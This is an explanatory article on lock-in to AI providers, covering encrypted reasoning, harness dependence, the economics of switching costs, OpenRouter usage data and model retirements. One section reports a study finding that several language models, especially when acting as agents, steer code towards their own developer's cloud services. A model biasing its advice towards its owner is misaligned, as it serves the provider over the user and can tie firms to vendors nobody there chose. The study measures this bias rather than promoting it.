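Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files. The most accurate candidate was Anthropic's successor to the old model, but it cost more and was available in only one of the four regions.

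The old prompt needed little work. Casey and colleagues tested five rewrites on Nova 2 Lite, some written by hand and some with automatic tools, and none was clearly better than the original on both sets of questions. They concluded that the original generalised "surprisingly well".

Verint had several advantages that other firms may lack. Its old model was weak by 2026 standards, so a replacement could easily improve on it. Each answer was short and could be checked against a document. The work of an agent that spends three hours changing a customer's software can't be checked as simply, and the agent also builds up a kind of working state that Verint's system didn't have.

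### Hidden working state

Providers return a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form because an agent needs it at its next step. Suppose the letting firm's agent has used two thousand tokens to work out that the landlord must pay for the boiler and that only one plumber covers the address. Working this out again after every tool call would be wasteful.

*Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, describes a field called the signature, which holds an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning. The harness must return this field unchanged with the result of a tool call, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the original text. Some models may also refuse requests to write out their reasoning in the answer. AWS's *Thinking encryption* notes that customers need to return the encrypted reasoning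 only when the model is using tools, so a simple chatbot can leave it out.

Long jobs create a second kind of hidden state. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness eventually has to shorten the history. OpenAI offers a feature called compaction, which replaces much of the history with a single encrypted item that keeps the important state in fewer tokens. According to OpenAI documentation quoted on its developer forum in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the item includes the model's earlier answers, its tool calls, their results and its reasoning. The user's own messages stay readable. Only OpenAI can decrypt the item for a model to use.

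The firm can limit the damage by keeping its own log. Its harness ran the tools and received the results, so the firm can save them all in plain text before OpenAI compacts them. If it moves an unfinished job to Claude or to a downloaded model, it can give the new model the log and a short summary. The log will include the plumber booking for Thursday but not the agent's reasoning behind it, so the new model may repeat some of that reasoning or reach a different conclusion.

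### What the hidden state is worth

OpenAI has measured how much retained state can affect a model's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize in which a player has to discover the rules without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Under those conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and runs them that way in its own products.

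ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more extreme result for a later model, tested on games that are not public. In a harness that works identically for every provider, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best. With OpenAI's hidden state and compaction, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where the model scored 17.5% with its own notes and 98% with the hidden state.

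*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the company Mozilla.ai about OpenAI's experiment, concludes that providers are locking in developers through state the developers can't read or move. Mozilla.ai has a commercial reason to draw this conclusion, since it is building a rival tool, Otari, which it promises will give developers control over their own AI infrastructure. But the article's description of the mechanism matches the providers' documentation.

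However, the scores compare one model with and without its retained reasoning, so they don't measure what a customer loses by switching providers. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic gives up OpenAI's hidden state but gets Anthropic's, and loses only the state of jobs already under way. If a job takes ten minutes, the letting firm can finish its current jobs and start new ones elsewhere. An agent that has worked on the same project for three weeks is much harder to move.

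The model plays better because it can build on its earlier reasoning, and it would presumably play just as well if that reasoning were left unencrypted for the customer to read. Providers have other reasons to hide the reasoning, since rivals could use it for distillation, but hiding it prevents the customer from taking it to another provider's model.

### Harnesses built around one model

Much of the letting firm's harness is ordinary software that would work with any model. But the parts that communicate with the provider use its names for settings, its way of describing tools and its method of returning hidden state, so a firm that changes provider has to rewrite them.

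These details can change even between one company's models. A harness that switches off reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5 will get an error if it sends the same instruction to Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI warns that reusing a history compacted with custom instructions can cause the system to drop later reasoning on its models from version 6.2 onwards.

Training creates a deeper tie. Mozilla.ai argues that the leading laboratories train their models inside their own harnesses, with particular tools for editing files or browsing, so the models do worse in anyone else's. OpenAI's account supports this for retained reasoning. OpenAI also notes that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model's features and quirks. If a firm has adapted its harness well to one model, a rival model will perform below its best on the first try, and the firm may wrongly conclude that the rival is worse.

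Published test scores have the same weakness. Claude Opus 5 held the record on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2% until OpenAI reported 38.3% with its two settings. OpenAI's figure came from the public games, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, accepted the settings because any customer can use them but acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between providers, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. Scores with each provider's own features are more useful to a buyer who wants the best performance, while scores from the neutral harness may be more useful to one who expects to switch often.

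### Fine-tuned versions and embeddings

Some customers go beyond prompts and pay for *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on their own examples. The letting firm might supply 5,000 letters that its staff approved. With a closed model, the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights, so the firm can use its fine-tuned version only through that provider. The firm still has the letters and can use them to fine-tune another provider's model, if that provider offers the service, but it would have to pay for the training again and repeat its tests.

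To find old letters on a similar subject, the firm converts each letter in its archive into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for lists that are close together. Different embedding models assign numbers in unrelated ways, so the firm can't compare a new letter's embedding from one model with old embeddings from another. If it switches models, it has to convert the whole archive again. This is usually cheap. At 10 cents per million tokens, converting 400,000 letters of 300 tokens each would cost $12. The firm would also need to readjust the threshold at which its software treats two letters as similar. Switching is difficult mainly if the firm kept the embeddings but threw away the letters.

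A *soft prompt* is a short list of numbers, learned by training, that takes the place of written instructions. A service can store one for each user to record that person's tastes. Soft prompts stop working when the service changes its model, and retraining tens of thousands of them is expensive. *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper method, which trains a small network called an adapter to convert one model's soft prompts into soft prompts for another.

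The researchers tested the adapter on predicting how users would rate films and other products on Amazon. Training it on 2,000 users took about half an hour, compared with 24 hours to retrain everyone's prompts. When they trained it on all users, its predictions were more accurate than those from full retraining. But the method works only if the customer can feed numbers directly into the new model and train the adapter through it. Open-weight models, which the researchers used, allow this. A closed model's usual API only accepts and returns text, so a customer can't use the method there.

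### Chat histories and memories

An individual's equivalent of the firm's archive is a few years of conversations and whatever the assistant has stored about the user. A person who has told ChatGPT about an allergy, a thesis topic and a dislike of bullet points doesn't want to explain all of this again to Claude.

Users can export their conversations fairly easily. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their chat histories as files, and Gemini users can do so through Google Takeout, the company's general export service. These files are useful as a record, but a new assistant doesn't automatically treat them as its own chat history.

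Import tools are meant to close that gap. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic and Google had both introduced ways to import memories from a rival assistant. The user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant to have it write out everything it has stored about them, then pastes the reply into the new one. Google also lets Gemini users upload chats exported from other services.

This method transfers a text summary written by the old assistant. The summary can omit things or get them wrong, and the user may not notice. The method probably works well for facts such as an allergy. It works less well for the many small adjustments an assistant makes when it can search hundreds of old conversations. Companies that gain customers from imports have the strongest reason to build such tools, but they depend on the old provider to keep answering requests for the summary.

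The problem is harder for businesses that let a provider store memory on behalf of their own users. Mozilla.ai's article argues that developers then can't easily search, correct or export particular facts, and that deleting sensitive data selectively is complicated, but it cites no measurements or named products. A firm can avoid the difficulty by keeping such facts in its own database and adding the relevant ones to each prompt, as the letting firm does with its tenancy records.

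### Advice that favours the model's owner

Ties can come from the code a model writes as well as from the things customers build or store. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba all sell cloud services such as databases, speech recognition and file storage. If a programmer asks an AI model for code that stores files and doesn't name a service, the model has to choose one.

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lean towards services from companies connected with their own developer. They call this *vertical integration bias*, after the economists' term for a company that owns several stages of production. Their benchmark, VIBENCH, has 20 Python programming scenarios. For each one, several of five companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM) offer a suitable documented service. One scenario, for example, asks for code that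 passes messages between programs, which all five companies' services can handle.

The difficulty is that a model may choose Amazon's storage simply because most programmers do. Catal and colleagues dealt with this by comparison. They tested ten models with a connection to one of the five companies and three controls without one: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For each scenario, they calculated

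bias = (share of the model's answers that use its own company's services) − (average share of the controls' answers that use the same company's services)

and then averaged over the scenarios, giving more weight to those with more answers. An answer that used two companies' services counted as half for each. If Gemini chose Google in 60% of its answers and the controls did so in 45%, Gemini's bias would be 15 points.

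The team first asked the 13 models for single pieces of code. With four tasks per scenario, three styles of request and five attempts at each, this produced 15,600 answers. Six of the ten connected models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own company. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 percentage points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9. Listing the alternatives in the request did not reliably reduce the bias.

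Next, the models worked as agents and wrote whole projects of ten files. Seven of the connected models and the three controls could do this. All seven connected models were biased towards their own company, and in six the bias was significantly larger than before. It reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.8 for Nova Pro and 18.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been biased against Google in single answers, but as an agent it was biased towards Google by 16.3 points.

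Each project also included four later files whose tasks did not technically require the service chosen in the first file. For example, a messaging project might include a file that translates text, which could use any company's translator. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file in 75.6% of projects. In those projects, Google's services accounted for 90.3% of the choices in these later files.

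A human programmer might also stay with one cloud company, to have a single bill and a single set of passwords. Catal and colleagues therefore compared the connected models with controls that had made the same first choice in the same scenario. Four of the five models they could compare this way stayed with their own company more often than the controls did, by 30 to 47 points, while the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly differed from the controls. They also gave three models a first file that already used a particular company. The models mostly followed the file's choice, and did so more closely when the company was their own.

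These checks make it hard to explain the results by popularity or tidiness alone. They don't reveal the cause, and Catal and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of intent. Google's models may have seen more of Google's documentation in training. The controls may also be biased, and the competing services differ somewhat in quality and popularity. The software identified each company's services by keyword, although it matched human judgement in 398 of 400 checked cases. The team counted OpenAI's models as connected to Microsoft because of the companies' partnership, though in single answers the bias remained positive when the team counted only OpenAI's own services.

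The study's twenty Python scenarios can't represent all of programming, and several of the models, including both Geminis, are old by now. It also didn't test Anthropic's models or measure how the models' choices affected anyone later. A programmer who reads the code can replace Google's translator with Amazon's before the project goes into use. But a programmer who accepts ten files from an agent without reading them may not notice the choice until the first bill arrives, when the firm already depends on a cloud company nobody there chose.

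### What a gateway solves

Many firms respond to these ties by using a *gateway*, a program or service between the harness and the providers. The harness sends every request to the gateway in one format. The gateway translates it for whichever model the firm has chosen and translates the answer back. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, and companies such as OpenRouter and Vercel run gateways as a service.

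A gateway removes most of the routine work of changing provider. The letting firm can try a new model by editing one line, compare prices, keep all its spending records in one place and send requests to another provider when one fails. This may be nearly all the firm needs to avoid lock-in for its simplest task, drafting a reply to a single message, provided it has already tested the second model.

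Hidden state is harder to move between providers, because a gateway can carry an encrypted item but can't translate it for another provider. Even carrying it correctly takes work. LiteLLM's release note *v1.63.0* describes a fix that made the gateway return Anthropic's signature in streamed answers, under the name Anthropic uses for it. Vercel tells customers that they can continue a conversation stored at OpenAI only if they use their own OpenAI key, because Vercel asks OpenAI not to store requests sent under Vercel's account. A firm that relies on stored conversations therefore needs a direct account with the provider, even though it bought the gateway to avoid such ties.

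An automatic fallback can also change the quality of answers without anyone noticing. When a gateway switches models mid-conversation, the tenant still gets a reply and the firm sees no error, but the new model may follow its instructions less reliably. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that firms record which model wrote each turn and watch the first answer after a switch especially closely. Before relying on a fallback, a firm can also replay old conversations through the substitute model to find the combinations that work badly. Two numbers per model explained at least 70% of the variation in Khraishi and colleagues' tests. One measures the model's effect on whichever model follows it, and the other measures its sensitivity to earlier answers by other models. A firm with nine models could therefore start with 18 numbers and test in detail only the pairs that depart from the pattern.

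A gateway can send requests to another provider, but it does not move fine-tuned versions, memories stored with the old provider or code that relies on one company's cloud. The gateway may also become a new single point of failure. If the letting firm sends every request through one hosted gateway, an outage there cuts it off from all its providers at once. The firm can run open-source gateway software on its own machines instead, but then it has to install updates itself whenever a provider changes its API.

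## What switching costs do to prices, and how often customers switch

Every tie to a model adds to the cost of leaving it. This lets the provider charge more, up to a limit the customer can calculate. Finding out whether providers do this is harder, because customers who stay with an expensive model may simply prefer it.

### The premium a provider can hold

Call the switching cost S. Suppose a rival would save the customer d dollars a month, and the customer expects the saving to last T months. Money saved later is worth slightly less than money today, so the customer discounts each month's saving at a monthly interest rate r. Moving pays when

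d × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] ÷ r > S

The factor multiplying d is today's value of receiving one dollar a month for T months. At 1% a month over a year, it is 11.26, not much less than 12, so over short periods the rule is close to d × T > S.

The same inequality gives the largest premium a provider can hold over an equally good rival. It is

S × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)]

per month, or roughly S ÷ T. The letting-software firm from the earlier examples faced $50,000 of rewriting and retesting. It would tolerate a premium of about $4,200 a month if it expected the rival's advantage to last one year, but only $2,100 if it expected two. In total, the discounted premium can't exceed S, because a customer who expected to pay more than that would do better to leave at once.

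Fast progress therefore weakens lock-in by continually producing rivals worth switching to, but also strengthens it by leaving customers less time to recover the cost of each switch.

The calculation assumes that the two models are equally good. If the customer's current model is worth $1,000 a month more to it than the other one, the provider can add that amount to the premium. An outsider who sees only the bill can't tell how much of the premium comes from the switching cost and how much from the customer's preference.

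### Discounts first, higher prices later

A provider that expects to earn a premium from locked-in customers will spend money to win them. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call the result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the theory. Economists also describe it as investing in customers and then harvesting them.

The simplest version has two years and identical providers. Suppose that serving the letting firm costs any provider $100,000 a year, and that switching would cost the firm $30,000. In the second year, its provider can charge just under $130,000, because moving to a rival that charges $100,000 would cost the firm $130,000 in total. In the first year, the firm isn't tied to any provider, so they compete for that future $30,000 by bidding the price down to $70,000. Ignoring interest, the firm pays $200,000 over the two years, which equals the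 cost of serving it.

Lock-in is harmless here because the firm received a discount in advance that offset the 30% markup in the second year. A regulator who looked only at the second year would find the markup and miss the discount.

Real markets rarely work so well. Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that in most models, sellers' early discounts don't give back all the profit they later make from locked-in customers. A seller that wins few customers this year can still win some of its rivals' less firmly tied customers later, so it has less reason to cut its price now. Buyers who expect high prices later also respond less to a discount. Klemperer found little convincing evidence from actual markets, though a few laboratory experiments also suggested that switching costs raise profits.

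Even if the total payment is fair, the price in each year misleads the customer. In Klemperer's example, a printer is sold below cost and its ink is expensive, so people buy too good a printer and then print too little. In the same way, a firm that buys tokens at a low introductory price might design an agent that calls the model forty times per letter, then ration the agent when the price goes up. A new provider's discount can also tempt customers to switch when its service is no better, and the cost of switching is then wasted.

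The discount also has to reach whoever pays the premium later. If the software firm keeps the early saving as profit but passes the later increase on to its letting agents, the agents pay the premium without having received the discount.

A provider that must charge new and old customers the same price has to compromise between a low price that attracts new customers and a high price that earns more from tied ones. The provider with the most tied customers will tend to charge the most, because it gains the most from a high price. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. In a 1988 model by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, the seller with existing customers concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Newcomers can then enter easily by serving new demand, and large market shares tend to shrink. Entry is still hard for a newcomer that must win over other sellers' existing customers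 to reach a workable size.

AI providers mostly post one price per token for all developers. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics, in the school's interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), takes these flat prices as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, which would place them in the investing stage of the theory.

But a provider can also harvest without raising a price. Using daily price and usage data from OpenRouter, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most closed models never change from their launch price. In an average week, prices changed for 0.9% of closed-model usage and 10.5% of open-model usage. Meanwhile, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. A customer who stays on an old closed model at a constant price therefore pays a growing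 premium over the alternatives. This doesn't prove that providers are harvesting, since they may expect customers to move to their newer models.

### A worked example at July 2026 prices

Suppose the letting-software firm has grown, and each month it sends 2 billion tokens to Claude Fable 5 and receives 400 million back. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it pays $40,000 a month. The same number of tokens would cost $12,000 on Kimi K3, at $3 and $15 per million. If moving costs $200,000, the monthly saving of $28,000 would cover that in just over seven months.

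However, the two models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on a large set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, while the median for other models was about 63 million. The total cost of running the tests, which reflects this difference, was $2,437 for Kimi K3 and $5,631 for Fable 5. Kimi K3 therefore cost 43% as much as Fable 5, rather than the 30% its list prices suggest. The table applies the same correction to three other models, and its last column shows how long the firm would take to recover $200,000 at the corrected bill.

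| Model | Monthly bill at list prices | Monthly bill corrected for token use | Months to recover $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $22,000 | $24,500 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K3 | $12,000 | $17,300 | 8.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4,600 | $5,100 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6,400 | $4,500 | 5.6 |

These corrections are rough. The tests mix reasoning, coding and general knowledge, and don't include letters to tenants. The Fable 5 figure comes from its "max" setting, so a firm using a lower setting probably has a smaller bill to cut. GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 also scored somewhat below the others.

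A model stays useful for about a year before its provider retires it or a better one arrives. Over twelve months, Kimi K3 would save the firm $272,000, or about $255,000 after discounting at 1% a month, so moving is worthwhile. But if the migration takes three months, during which the firm still pays for Fable 5, the remaining nine months save only $204,000, and a small error in any of the estimates would mean the firm loses money by moving. The rival's lead can also disappear quickly. Taboga notes that within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index.

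With a switching cost of $200,000 and a year to recover it, Anthropic could charge about $16,700 a month more than Kimi K3's corrected bill, or about $34,000 in all, before switching would save the firm money. Anthropic charges $40,000. If the firm's estimates are right and it stays anyway, it must value something else about Fable 5 at $6,000 a month or more. That could be better answers, or speed, since Fable 5 produced 73 tokens a second in the tests, compared with 33 for Kimi K3.

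The best time to leave may be when the old provider retires its model, because the firm then has to retest everything anyway. If moving to Anthropic's next model would cost $80,000, choosing Kimi K3 instead would add only $120,000, which the firm would recover in a little over five months if the new Anthropic model costs the same as Fable 5. Verint, a customer-service software company, moved from Anthropic to Alibaba's Qwen when Anthropic was retiring the model it used.

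Savings also grow with the number of tokens a firm uses, while the cost of rewriting and retesting its software hardly changes. A firm with the same software and ten times the traffic would recover its $200,000 in under a month, while one with a tenth of the traffic would need more than seven years. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

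### How customers behaved in 2025

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index and found that open-weight models were 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same score. In a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which uses only OpenRouter data, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the difference at about 90%. Despite the lower prices, open models' share of OpenRouter tokens was no higher in December 2025 than in January, at about 25%, after reaching 45% in August.

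Within these totals, customers changed models often. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

But customers who changed models often stayed with the same provider. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new one grew, while use of the main competitors' models did not obviously change. Demirer and colleagues found that the old model lost almost exactly as much use as the new one gained. The rate at which customers change models therefore overstates their willingness to leave a provider.

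Changes in the leading provider are better evidence that customers move between providers, but free usage helped xAI's rise. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, reports that xAI gave some usage away for a period. Giving a product away is the most extreme form of the "invest" stage, and it attracts customers who may leave when the free period ends.

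The evidence on multi-homing is also weaker than it first appears. Fradkin found that two programming tools and two apps for chatting with fictional characters each used models from several companies. But an app's total usage combines the choices of many users, each of whom may use only one model.

Using firm-level data from Microsoft Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single one, which suggests that they were trying out the others rather than relying on them. The large companies that told Andreessen Horowitz they use several model families may also use some of them only lightly.

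However, Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time. A firm that used GPT-4o and a smaller OpenAI model counts as a user of two models, although it depends on one developer. If the firm also had an account with Anthropic, the Azure data wouldn't show it. The figures therefore reveal very little about how firms divided their work among providers.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tries to put a value on customers' attachment to closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. The best open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading closed model's score on that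 test in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025.

To calculate the forgone savings, Nagle and Yue checked whether each closed model, in each week from June to August, had an open alternative that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Where it did, they worked out what customers would have saved by moving all their use to that alternative. The savings came to between 57% and 80% of OpenRouter's revenue, depending on the benchmark and on which open model they chose when several qualified, with a median of 70.6%. Applying the median to an estimated worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives forgone savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

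Eastwood, who interviewed Nagle for *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, points out that the estimate leaves out the cost of moving. In the rule above, it adds up every d and ignores every S. A customer who would have to spend a full year's savings on the move loses nothing that year by staying. Nagle and Yue also acknowledge that part of the inefficiency would disappear if some customers moved to newer, cheaper closed models.

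The size of the market is also doubtful. Nagle and Yue take a Menlo Ventures figure of $8.6 billion as spending for the first half of 2025 and project $35.1 billion for the year. But Demirer and colleagues cite the same Menlo report as showing a rise from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle, which looks like an annual rate measured at two dates. If so, and if growth continued at the same pace, the market for the whole year was slightly under $10 billion and the forgone savings were about $7 billion. Nagle and Yue's two other methods give even larger estimates of the market, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, but each scales up OpenRouter's total using a single company's figures.

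The percentage saving is more reliable than the dollar total because it comes directly from observed prices and usage. But it reflects all of the customers' reasons for staying, good and bad. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, qualities that benchmarks miss, the legal protection an established supplier offers, security worries, and ignorance of cheaper models. Nagle also told Eastwood that some companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public, a mistake they could correct without rewriting any software.

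### The change in 2026

OpenRouter's traffic had changed a lot by the summer of 2026. Taboga estimated weekly usage of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four leading American laboratories. The figures are in trillions of tokens, and the column for all other models is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Week beginning | All models | Four laboratories' closed models | All other models | Four laboratories' share |
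|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

In the six months to July 2026, use of the four laboratories' closed models almost tripled, but they lost most of their share because use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. These other models are mostly open-weight but include closed ones from smaller developers. The last week of data began four days after the release of Kimi K3, so curiosity may have inflated that week's figures.

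The theory of switching costs would predict this. A new project has no old prompts to rewrite, so its developer can choose the cheapest adequate model, while existing projects stay with their current providers. The established providers then keep growing but lose share. The totals would look the same if customers used the expensive models for difficult work and that work grew more slowly, and they can't show whether any particular customer switched.

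Token counts also exaggerate the loss of revenue. If the average prices that Nagle and Yue found in 2025 still applied, the four laboratories' 23% of tokens in July would have brought in about 70% of the spending, down from 93% in January. Prices have changed, so these percentages only illustrate how a provider can lose most of a market by volume and still receive most of the spending.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, and they chose a service designed to make changing models easy. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mainly app developers, many of them at young companies. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens in their data, and role-play for about 15%. The figures exclude direct purchases from a provider, such as a bank buying Claude from Anthropic, and use of the ChatGPT app. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles 1% or less of the market. Menlo estimates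 that open-weight models have a much smaller share of usage among American enterprises than on OpenRouter.

Nagle and Yue argued in 2025 that this bias strengthened their case, because if even OpenRouter's flexible customers preferred closed models, other customers probably preferred them more strongly. The same bias makes the 2026 figures weak evidence about other customers. Flexible customers would be the first to choose cheaper models, and companies with more to rewrite might follow much later or not at all.

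### Lock-in or preference

Changing models on OpenRouter is easy, so technical switching costs can't explain much of the behaviour there in 2025, although testing the results properly still takes work. Fradkin found strong demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a programming test (72.9% against 60.4%). Programmers may have noticed qualities the test missed, or their tools may have worked better with Claude.

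Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, found a similar divide between open and closed models. Using data from August 2025 to February 2026, Lisk estimated how a price increase for one group of models, such as a company's flagships, affects demand for others. A 10% increase for a closed group would raise demand for another closed group by about 1.3%, but demand for an open group by less than 0.1%. Price increases for open groups showed the same pattern. Lisk's statistical model assumes that customers divide the market into open and closed models, and estimates only how strong that divide is. If the estimates are right, many customers hardly consider switching between open and closed models, even when switching is technically easy.

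Some customers pay little attention to price even when they could buy the same model for less. Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model at very different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host whose price is 10% lower sells only about 11% more tokens. That is a small response, given that customers can switch hosts without changing their prompts. Hosts do differ in speed and reliability, and customers may take time to react to price changes. But the result makes it hard to use price gaps to measure lock-in, since large gaps persist even where almost nothing locks customers in.

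Aubakirova and colleagues see stronger signs of lock-in. They followed groups of users who started using a model in the same month. Most soon left, but about 40% of those who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May were still active in the fifth month. They argue that these users had found the first model able to do a particular job, then built systems around it that made it hard to leave. That is plausible, but their data don't measure switching costs, and users who were simply happy with a model would also stay. They also count someone who upgraded from Claude 4 Sonnet to a later Claude model as having left.

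In the same data, some users left DeepSeek's models and came back a month or two later, probably after trying alternatives. These users, at least, could leave and return easily, so they weren't locked in and came back because they preferred DeepSeek.

OpenRouter's users have the least to lose by switching, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a company with a fine-tuned model, three-week agent jobs and a harness built around one provider. A direct test would compare which models new and existing customers of the same size choose for the same kind of work on the same date. If new customers chose Claude as often as existing ones did, preference would explain most of the loyalty, whereas a much lower rate among new customers would suggest switching costs. Providers could make part of this comparison from their own account records, but OpenRouter's public data are mostly totals and can't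 be used to separate the two groups.

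## What providers have done with their control

A customer who stays with a closed model, whether from preference or because switching costs too much, must accept the provider's later decisions. Many of these are routine, such as switching off an old version. Others apply only to particular customers or kinds of work. In June 2026, one provider weakened some of its model's answers without telling the people who received them.

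### Retiring old models

When a provider deprecates a model version, it usually suggests a replacement. The old version works normally until the shutdown date. After that, requests that name it fail, so a customer who missed the announcement finds out when their software stops working.

Providers retire models mainly because an old model occupies chips that a newer one could use. Suppose one version needs eight chips in each of five regions, at $2 per chip per hour. Keeping it available costs about $700,000 a year, regardless of how much it is used. That is less than a tenth of a cent per request if customers send it a billion requests a year, but 70 cents if most of them have moved on and it receives only a million. Staff also have to maintain and test every version on offer. Anthropic gave a similar reason in a 2025 statement on retirement, saying that the cost of keeping models available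 grows with the number it serves.

A company may retire a model from its app and its API at different times. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who had grown attached to GPT-4o. It removed three versions of GPT-5.1 on 11 March, about four months after releasing them. All of these models stayed in the API. Business, enterprise and education customers could also keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Individual subscribers who wanted to use GPT-4o after 13 February needed a developer account and a separate chat program.

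Customers who buy through an intermediary depend on its retirement dates as well as the developer's. On 13 January, GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced that its assistant Copilot would drop Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 on 17 February, although OpenAI still offered GPT-5 through its own API. The original list also included a Google model that GitHub later decided to keep. GitHub corrected the post on 19 February, two days after the retirement date, so some customers may have replaced a model they could have kept using.

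For businesses, the main effect is that the provider chooses when they must migrate. The customer-service company Verint has to find, test and install a replacement in every affected product before the provider withdraws the old model, and Casey and colleagues describe the time available as short.

### Research on models that no longer exist

A better replacement doesn't help a researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much published research in computational linguistics relies on models that providers have withdrawn or plan to withdraw. It examines the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, which on 24 June 2026 held 74,029 papers with readable text published since 2018.

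The team had an open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4, read every paper and list the models its authors had run, leaving out those they only cited. In a manual check of 425 extracted models, 94.6% were correct, and a second open-weight model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, agreed with Gemma's lists 96.7% of the time. The researchers then matched the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to each company's published release, deprecation and shutdown dates.

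They found that 20,575 papers used at least one closed model from these three companies, including nearly half of all papers published since 2023. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the 20,575 papers. The table shows how many of them relied on withdrawn models.

| Papers using closed models from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one version deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
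| At least one version shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every version shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The third row includes any paper that lost at least one model, even if it compared ten and other researchers could still check most of its results. The last row is the strictest measure and counts only the 1,348 papers whose closed-model experiments can no longer be rerun at all through an official service. At least 7,600 further papers used a version whose shutdown the provider had announced but not yet carried out. Dong and colleagues also found that almost three times as many papers cited a deprecated model by the middle of 2026 as in late 2025.

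These counts involve some guesswork, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Many others gave a family name such as "GPT-4", and for these Dong and colleagues used the whole family's dates, since providers usually discontinue a line of models together. More than a quarter of the mentions, often just "ChatGPT", matched no dated version, so the researchers treat their totals as lower bounds. That is probably right overall, though the family dates may be wrong for some papers.

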